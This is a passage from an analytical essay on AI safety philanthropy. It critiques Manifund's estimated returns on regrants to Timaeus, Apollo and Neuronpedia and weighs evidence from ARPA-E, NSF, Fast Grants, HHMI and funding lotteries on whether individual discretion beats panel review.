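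ChinaTalk's subscribers grew from 26,000 to 51,000 between the first regrant and April 2025. Public interest in Chinese AI was also growing, so the regrants don't explain all of the increase. But they were larger than ChinaTalk's whole yearly budget and let its founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting, so they very likely contributed.

### Apollo's last dollars and Neuronpedia's first

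Apollo Research received far more from regrantors than Neuronpedia did, but needed the money less. Apollo launched in May 2023 with eight people and had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before the regrants arrived. Manifund is usually less keen to fund projects that have already raised more than $1 million, and it admits that Apollo is a less exciting success than some of the others. The regrants increased Apollo's early funding by about a sixth. Without them, Apollo would probably still exist and would still have tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps with one or two fewer people at the start.

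Neuronpedia had no funding before Chen and Abramovitch gave it $2,500 in July 2023. Its founder planned a game about the inner workings of language models. The game didn't last, and Neuronpedia became a set of open tools for studying how AI models work inside. Abramovitch and Chen also gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been doing similar research on his own for six months. Bloom spent another six months on it, released a widely used software library, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two projects eventually worked together.

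The Neuronpedia grant was a good bet on a person rather than a plan, since the plan changed. Someone who builds a website for $2,500 might have built it for nothing, but a grant that small can be worthwhile even if it probably made no difference. Suppose the tools are worth $1 million to the field. If there was a 1 percent chance that they would not exist without the grant, its expected value was $10,000, four times what it cost. The regrants to Apollo would need to have added $1.34 million of value to do equally well per dollar.

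Manifund instead estimates a tenfold return on Apollo, based on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million for its public-benefit corporation in 2026. The estimate measures Apollo's growth since the regrants, so it would be the same even if Apollo's other funders had been ready to cover the whole $335,000.

### How Manifund calculates a 53-fold return

Timaeus is the most important case because Manifund argues that it alone justifies the entire regranting programme. The organisation studies how the internal structure of a neural network develops during training, a field called developmental interpretability. It began planning in June 2023 (Timaeus, 2023). Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland then requested funding on Manifund's site for a six-month research project. Weinberg offered to match other regrantors' contributions at 10 percent, and Hubinger took up her offer. Kidd and Abramovitch also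 contributed, bringing the total to $143,200.

SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also includes researchers from AISI. Coefficient made its $160 million grant in July.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant and divides this by everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

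0.20 × $160,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53.

At that rate, the $143,200 would have grown to $7.6 million, compared with a total regranting budget of $5.2 million up to then.

The 20 percent is a cautious choice. Four of the seven people Resolution names as its founding team came from Timaeus, and Manifund considers half the credit a natural starting point. It chose a lower figure because Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, may account for much of Coefficient's confidence.

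Manifund also says that it treats all donations in a calendar year as a single funding round and assumes that the organisation sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year. If donors buy a fraction f of Timaeus each year, its value was $599,700 / f in 2023 and $32 million / f in 2026, a 53-fold increase whatever f is.

However, start-ups usually raise money by issuing new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had done this in 2024, 2025 and 2026, each time giving new investors a fraction f of the company, the 2023 donors would have kept (1 – f)³ of their original stake. With f at 20 percent, they would have kept 51 percent, and the $7.6 million would fall to $3.9 million. The regrants would repay the whole $5.2 million only if f were about 12 percent or less.

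The size of the later grant is also less certain than Manifund's calculation suggests. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that only $108 million is guaranteed. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The table shows what the same regrants would be worth under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of the 2023 regrants |
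|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets half the credit | $19.1M |
| Only the guaranteed $108 million counts | $5.2M |
| Later donors get new shares, 20 percent each year | $3.9M |
| Guaranteed money only, and new shares | $2.6M |

With the guaranteed money alone, the exact figure is slightly below the $5.2 million budget. Manifund's claim therefore depends on judgment calls, but even the lowest value in the table is 18 times what the regrantors gave.

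Some of the growth also has little to do with Timaeus. Resolution points out that AI safety funding as a whole is growing quickly and that Coefficient can now make much larger grants. An investor would compare a share's return with the market's. If the typical AI safety organisation raised three times as much in 2026 as in 2023, Timaeus's 53-fold growth was about 18 times the typical growth.

### What a later grant can tell a donor

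Manifund has good reasons for looking at later grants. It may take decades to learn whether a research programme made AI safer, which is too late to help donors choose regrantors. Start-up investors face a similar delay, so they look at whether better-informed investors later pay more for a company's shares. Coefficient has professional staff, had already made two grants to Timaeus, and was willing to commit a very large sum, so its support is much better evidence than a grantee's own rating out of ten.

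Manifund also wants good early donors to gain more influence, and the lack of such a reward is a problem. The regrantors who backed Timaeus received nothing when Resolution got its grant. A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that a large funder repay a project's first supporters, much as SFF repays speculation grants. But simple repayment would have returned $143,200 to the regrantors, far less than $7.6 million.

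The comparison with a start-up fails because Coefficient's $160 million grant doesn't buy an asset. Someone who buys a tenth of a company for $1 million owns a stake that they think is worth at least that much and may be able to sell. Coefficient owns no part of Resolution, and the grant is what Resolution's research will cost. If the research achieves nothing, a larger grant wastes more money, but Manifund's formula still gives the early donors a higher return.

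Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and it isn't confident that AI systems will be able to automate enough alignment research in time. When it launched, it said that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how developers build the most advanced AI systems. Those nonprofits presumably include Timaeus.

By 2025, Timaeus had produced encouraging but more modest results. The original project was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Richardson thought it was, citing numerous papers, a conference and talks at three leading AI companies, but admitted to not being well placed to judge the research.

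Earlier grants can also influence later ones. Hoogland is fairly sure that Manifund's public support played a significant role in securing money from SFF and others. This is a benefit of publishing grants. But if SFF gave partly because the regrantors had, and later funders gave partly because SFF had, the grants reflect fewer independent judgements than they seem to.

### What would have happened to Timaeus anyway

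Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without the regrants, but that they helped it start several months sooner. The founders had begun planning two months before they got the money.

Manifund thinks a few months can be very valuable. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it automates AI research. If that happens, safety research that arrives three months earlier might matter enormously. But a project that starts three months earlier doesn't necessarily finish that much earlier. Timaeus might have had to wait anyway, either for SFF's decision or for a good candidate to hire.

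A rough calculation shows how much depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that Timaeus would never have got going without the regrants. Suppose also that Coefficient would then have spent Timaeus's $32 million share of the grant on something 90 percent as good. The regrants' expected contribution is

$32,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = $320,000.

That is still more than twice what they cost, before counting the value of an earlier start. It would make this an excellent grant, but it is a small fraction of the $7.6 million and far too little to repay the programme. To reach $5.2 million, the two factors would have to multiply to about 16 percent, as they would if there were a 40 percent chance that the regrants were essential and Coefficient's next best option were 40 percent worse. The calculation also assumes that the research is worth what Coefficient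 paid for it, although it might be worth much more or nothing at all.

Manifund's calculation can give a higher or lower figure than this one. If the regrants were essential, the four regrantors could claim to have caused the whole $32 million. SFF could make the same claim if Timaeus would have closed without its grant. Company shares avoid this double counting because they add up to 100%. Claims about who made the difference can add up to more than that, so they shouldn't be summed, though they help a donor decide what to fund.

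Manifund singled out Timaeus after seeing the results of 331 grants to 201 projects. A venture fund counts its one great success when it calculates its return, and Manifund can reasonably do the same. If the $7.6 million figure were right, the programme would have repaid its cost even if the other 200 projects had achieved nothing. Picking the success afterwards is a problem only if donors want to know whether the same people will find another.

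Chen's *What happened to impact markets* describes Manifund's plan for demonstrations with pretend money. If Manifund wants donors to trust them, it will have to publish the same calculation for its other grants, including those whose value has fallen to zero.

### How often the better regrantor looks worse

Suppose two regrantors, Iris and Jonas, each make 20 grants. Each of Iris's grants has a 10 percent chance of becoming a big success, and each of Jonas's has a 5 percent chance. A donor who knew these odds would give the money to Iris, but the donor can see only how many successes each regrantor has had.

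If each grant succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k successes in 20 grants is

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 – p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 grants. Iris has a 12 percent chance of no success at all, and Jonas has a 26 percent chance of at least two. Comparing every possible pair of results gives the first row of this table. The second row makes successes rarer, with a 2 percent chance for Iris and 1 percent for Jonas.

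| Chance of success per grant | Iris ahead | Tied | Jonas ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 61% | 21% | 17% |
| 2% and 1% | 28% | 59% | 13% |

In the first case, Jonas looks better than Iris about one time in six, and the donor sees no difference between them about one time in five. In the second case, the donor usually sees no success from either. A success as rare as Timaeus, which Manifund thinks may have been the best AI safety grant of 2023, is probably closer to the second case.

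Iris and Jonas would each have to make about 170 grants in the first case, and about 900 in the second, before Iris had a 95 percent chance of being ahead. Manifund's regrantors averaged about 11 grants each in the 15-month 2025 cycle. At that rate, making 170 grants would take almost 20 years.

The problem gets worse when a donor picks the best record from a large group. Suppose 22 regrantors, the number on Manifund's dashboard, each make 20 grants, and all are exactly as good as Jonas. Each would have one success on average, but there is an 82 percent chance that at least one would have three or more and so look like an outstanding judge of projects.

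A donor should therefore change budgets gradually. If the donor starts out thinking a regrantor is equally likely to be as good as Iris or as good as Jonas, the probability that the regrantor is as good as Iris after 20 grants is 25 percent with no successes, only 60 percent with two, and 76 percent with three. A larger budget is reasonable after three successes, but a regrantor with none could still be as good as Iris.

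These calculations assume that successes are independent and that each regrantor finds their own. In Manifund's list, Hubinger and Abramovitch each helped fund three of the six successes, but two of the three, Timaeus and Apollo, were the same for both. Weinberg and Kidd also helped fund Timaeus, relying partly on Hubinger's endorsement. Timaeus therefore counts as a great success for four people, though it may reflect the good judgement of only one of them.

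Measuring an outcome more common than rare large successes would separate good regrantors from weaker ones much sooner. If 60 percent of Iris's projects and 30 percent of Jonas's produced useful work within two years, she would be ahead after 20 grants each more than 95 percent of the time. Sempere's ratings were an attempt at this, and a funder could have an outsider repeat them for every grant in a round. But this would work only if the regrantors whose projects do well after two years also find the rare large successes. That might not hold, since such a measure might have counted Neuronpedia's game as a failure.

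## What science funding shows about individual discretion

For decades, science funders have counted papers and patents, which researchers produce whether or not they make a breakthrough. No study seems to have given regrantors and a panel the same applications for work on catastrophic risks and compared the results. The FTX Future Fund's comparison of regranting with an open call came fairly close, but the two routes attracted different projects, and the fund closed too soon to compare their results.

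Even in science funding, there is little evidence on individual discretion. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) note in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* that agencies are reluctant to experiment with their own procedures and have usually reformed them based on intuition.

### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney studied the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. Its programme directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside experts score every proposal from 1 to 5, but the director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Researchers can therefore compare the directors' choices with what a panel would have chosen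 from the same applications.

The data cover 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney compared the projects that were funded with the same number of top-scoring proposals, ranked by average score. The battery programme, for example, funded nine of 74 proposals, so they compared those with the nine that scored highest. Across all programmes, 55 percent of completed projects would not have been funded if scores alone had decided. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent, the overall rejection rate. Directors evidently paid some attention to the reviews but overruled them about half the time.

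Directors were more likely to fund a proposal if at least one reviewer rated it very highly, and a low score from another reviewer didn't deter them. The S-process has the same preference built into its algorithm. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. This result could be due to chance, since the analysis covered 15 words. Even if none of them mattered, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one would pass such a strict statistical test.

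By the end of 2015, 165 of the projects had finished. The table compares those that would have missed the cut with the rest, after adjusting for the programme, the size of the award and the type of organisation. The last column is a 95 percent range calculated from the published standard errors.

| Result | All projects | Difference for projects below the cut | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | –5.5 points | –20 to +9 |
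| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | –20 to +25 |
| Progress towards the market, such as private investment | 32% | +3.1 points | –14 to +20 |

The data are too imprecise to confirm Goldstein and Kearney's conclusion that the two groups performed equally well on average. They are consistent with the directors' unpopular choices being anywhere from 15 percentage points less likely to 15 points more likely to lead to a patent application. Projects whose worst review was especially harsh were 14 points less likely to lead to one. That was one of 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance, but it is a reason to read a harsh review before overruling it.

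Nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved, so these data can't rule out that those proposals would have done much better than the projects the directors chose. Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies that have ARPA-E funding.

Other research has found that ARPA-E's projects produce more patents and publications than those of other funders in the US Department of Energy. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) credits the agency's culture of openness and empowerment with encouraging its staff to take risks. But directors also manage projects closely after choosing them, so the better results could come from how they manage projects rather than how they choose them.

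For regranting, the study is mildly encouraging. It shows that experts with discretion choose differently from a panel, and that any downside isn't obvious. But an ARPA-E director works full time, sees every proposal in the programme, and has written criticism from several experts along with the applicant's reply. A Manifund regrantor with five hours a month usually has none of this. S-process evaluators are closer to the ARPA-E director's position because they hear their colleagues' objections before deciding. When an ARPA-E director has a conflict of interest, another director handles the proposal. Kleinwaks did the same for Becker, but at ARPA-E this is standard practice.

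The outcomes carry over less well, because a funder can count patents but not averted catastrophes.

### Small grants that skip outside review

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme with grants closer in size to a regrantor's. From 1990 to 2006, NSF staff could award Small Grants for Exploratory Research on their own judgement after reading a proposal a few pages long. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, counted 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million. Most began with a conversation between the researcher and a staff member, which helps explain why 76 percent of proposals succeeded in 2005, more than three times the rate for proposals that went to reviewers.

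In their evaluation for NSF, Wagner and Alexander surveyed more than 4,000 recipients, and 80 percent replied. A quarter said it was extremely important to them that a panel might find their idea too risky, new, unconventional or controversial. Two thirds had used the results in an ordinary grant proposal or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73 percent had won the grant and 9 percent were still waiting for a decision. One early recipient wanted to read DNA by passing it through a tiny hole called a nanopore, a method nobody had yet suggested in a refereed journal. His work helped start a new field of research.

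In their evaluation, Wagner and Alexander claim that more than 10 percent of the grants led to transformative results, compared with the 3 percent that a National Academies report had suggested for risky research. This is hard to believe, because 10 percent would be about 500 grants, and they describe this level of success as creating whole new fields of science. They found their examples through comments from the recipients and NSF staff, then checked them against citations and other documents. They had no control group, so the figure can't show whether these grants did better than NSF's ordinary ones.

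They also took the high success rate as a sign that staff had been too cautious, because a risky programme should fail often. This reasoning has some merit, but it makes the programme nearly impossible to judge, because a lower success rate could have meant either that staff were bolder or that they chose badly. Hits-based giving has the same problem when a funder treats failures as evidence of ambition.

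The evaluation gives stronger evidence that staff rarely used their freedom. They could spend up to 5 percent of NSF's funds this way, but a 2001 review found that they were spending about 0.6 percent. Staff also underused the programme's successor, EAGER. The Good Science Project quotes a 2014 report in *Science* that EAGER was giving out a fifth of what some senior officials wanted, apparently because many staff were uncomfortable making grants without outside reviewers.

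That finding probably carries over to regranting, since more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants by June 2022. Regrantors have other jobs. NSF's staff also had ordinary grants to manage, and reviewers would share the blame if one of those went wrong. David Lang proposes in an essay for the Good Science Project that agencies hire programme managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants. BlueDot's rapid grants programme is already close to this. It has one full-time grantmaker and has made more than a thousand grants.

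### Fast Grants

Manifund's emphasis on speed comes partly from Fast Grants, which funded COVID-19 research. Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with it during a five-minute call in March 2020, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), the organisers' account published by a16z, describes a form that took less than half an hour to fill in and a first round of decisions within 48 hours. The organisers received more than 6,000 applications, raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

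Fast Grants used a panel, although it is often cited in favour of individual discretion. At least three of its 20 reviewers read each application it funded. They didn't have to agree, because the organisers were looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Each reviewer worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application, about as little as SFF's evaluators had in 2026. The organisers doubt that more time would have changed many decisions, but they don't report re-reviewing any applications to check.

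In a later survey of recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The organisers don't say how many people answered. They think most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere, and their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner, a much smaller effect than the recipients described. A regrantor who asks grantees what they would have done without the money can expect similarly generous answers.

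The speed didn't always help. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and other administrators were slow to approve them. A quick grant saves time only if a lack of money is delaying the project. An AI safety researcher who is waiting for a visa or access to a company's model won't start any sooner.

Many of the grants went to people at the top 20 institutions, who often had little or no other money for the work. The organisers had expected to be most useful to scientists outside famous universities. Much of the money in regranting also goes to well-known organisations. In both cases the recipients may have needed the money, but they were not very hard to find.

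Fast Grants' four-minute reviews would be difficult to copy in AI safety. Only people who already ran a laboratory or research programme and were working on COVID-19 could apply, so reviewers could largely assume that applicants were capable and their topic was useful. But many applicants to the platforms are starting their first project, and experts disagree about whether whole areas of AI safety research are useful.

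### Freedom for the researcher

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third. He instead put nearly all his effort into that project and later shared a Nobel Prize for the results.

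*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a study of scientists who officially have that kind of freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity, funds people instead of projects. Its investigators typically get five years of support and at least one renewal, and those who lose their position get two more years of funding to wind down. NIH's standard grants fund a specific project and usually last three to five years.

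The study compares 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists. The prizes were small, so most winners still needed money from NIH. Azoulay and colleagues left out 49 people who had no close match in the other group, then measured how each scientist's output changed after the appointment date. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers looked like an investigator's.

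"Incentives and Creativity" estimates that appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigator increased a scientist's publications by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if they were taking more risks.

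The study can't fully separate the effects of freedom from those of money and talent. The institute's research budgets are generous, and its investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. The judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The larger difficulty in applying the study to regranting is that the scientists had discretion over their own work, but a panel chose the scientists. The study therefore supports long, flexible grants to excellent people, whoever chooses them. Regrantors can make such grants, and the Neuronpedia grant turned out well because its founder could change the plan. But the median grant in Manifund's 2025 cycle was about $6,500, which is too little to support anyone for five years.

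In the Fast Grants survey, 78 percent of scientists said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. The benefits of that freedom may take time to appear. The Hughes investigators did not pull ahead of the prize winners until four or five years after their appointments, so a review of regrants after a year or two could miss most of the effect.

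### What panel scores can predict

Panels' scores may still be useful, though studies disagree about how well they predict results. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined nearly 30 years of NIH grants and found that applications with better scores produced more publications and citations. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data the following year and found, according to Goldstein and Kearney's summary, that the scores predicted performance only among the very best applications and not for most grants. A separate study of one NIH institute found no relationship between scores and performance after accounting for grant size.

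All three studies could be right even if panels are better judges than the last two suggest. Rejected applications produce no results to count, so researchers can test the scores only on applications that reviewers already liked. Suppose the correlation between scores and later results would be 0.50 if NIH funded every application. If it funded only the top fifth, the correlation among funded applications would fall to about 0.26 because their scores vary less (assuming that scores and results both follow a bell curve).

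Panels are therefore probably better at rejecting weak applications than at ranking good ones. This fits the finding that NIH reviewers agreed poorly when they scored only applications that had eventually won funding. It also fits the Future Fund's open call, where only the borderline applications were hard to judge.

However, predicting citations partly means predicting what other scientists will like. Goldstein and Kearney cite an experiment in which reviewers systematically gave lower scores to more novel proposals. Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH's reviewers gave worse scores to applications from Hughes investigators than to those from prize winners, although the investigators' papers were more successful. The investigators may have written weaker applications because they needed the money less, but the reviewers may also have been penalising unusual ideas. A panel that reviews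 work on catastrophic risks could easily have the same bias.

### Drawing lots

A panel that can't rank the applications in the middle could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak applications, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. Casadevall and Fang called for lotteries to allocate medical research funding in 2014, and the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy have since drawn lots among applications of similar quality.

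A lottery saves reviewers from long arguments and gives applicants without connections the same chance as everyone else in the pool. It also discards any information that scores could have provided about the pool, which may be little but is probably not zero. A harmful project that gets past the reviewers still needs luck to win a lottery, whereas an applicant rejected by one regrantor can keep approaching others until one agrees.

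Lotteries can't replace the most useful thing regrantors do, which is to find people who haven't applied for anything. A lottery would have helped Robert Long, for example, only if he had already written a proposal.

Funding lotteries appeal to this field mainly because they create a fair comparison group. Chance decides who gets the money, so any large difference between winners and losers is probably due to the grant. A funder could then measure counterfactual impact instead of asking grantees to guess it. Suppose 40 percent of projects would produce something useful within two years without a grant, and 60 percent would with one. The funder would need about 95 winners and 95 losers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $14,000 each, the average in Manifund's 2025 cycle, the 95 grants would cost about $1.3 million, less than regrantors gave away in that cycle.

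The same lottery could compare regrantors with a panel. Both would read every application and record their choices before the draw, and someone who didn't know those choices would later assess the winners. The comparison would need more grants, because only the projects on which they disagreed would be informative. It also wouldn't detect a success as rare as Timaeus.

### Letting every scientist pass money on

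*From funding agencies to scientific agency* (2014), by Johan Bollen and colleagues, proposes a system that resembles regranting, with every scientist as a regrantor. Each scientist would receive the same amount every year without applying, and would have to pass on a fixed share of everything they receive to other scientists of their choice.

If b is the yearly payment and f is the share that scientists pass on, the average scientist eventually receives b / (1 – f) a year. With a payment of $100,000 and a share of one half, that is $200,000. The money would divide like this:

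| Scientist | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chosen by nobody | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| One of two friends who give only to each other | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The last row shows the system's main weakness, which is that two scientists whom nobody else would fund can each double what they keep by exchanging money. A ban on direct exchanges wouldn't fix this, because three friends who pass money in a circle do equally well. Stricter rules could forbid gifts to colleagues and co-authors, but in a field as small as AI safety those are often the people who know the work best. Manifund avoids most of this because its regrantors generally can't pay themselves, and the people they fund have nothing to pass back.

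Bollen's system would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, because thousands of people would have money to give.

A donor could borrow the idea without these features. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. With the same money, a donor could give 200 researchers $10,000 each, on condition that they give it all away and that none of it goes to anyone in the group. If each researcher spent five hours on this, they would spend 1,000 hours in total, compared with 780 a year for 13 regrantors working the recommended five hours a month. The donor would draw on the knowledge of people in many more parts of the field, and no researcher could give a friend more than $10,000. But few of the 200 could fund another researcher for six months without persuading others to contribute, which would take away some of the speed that makes regranting useful.
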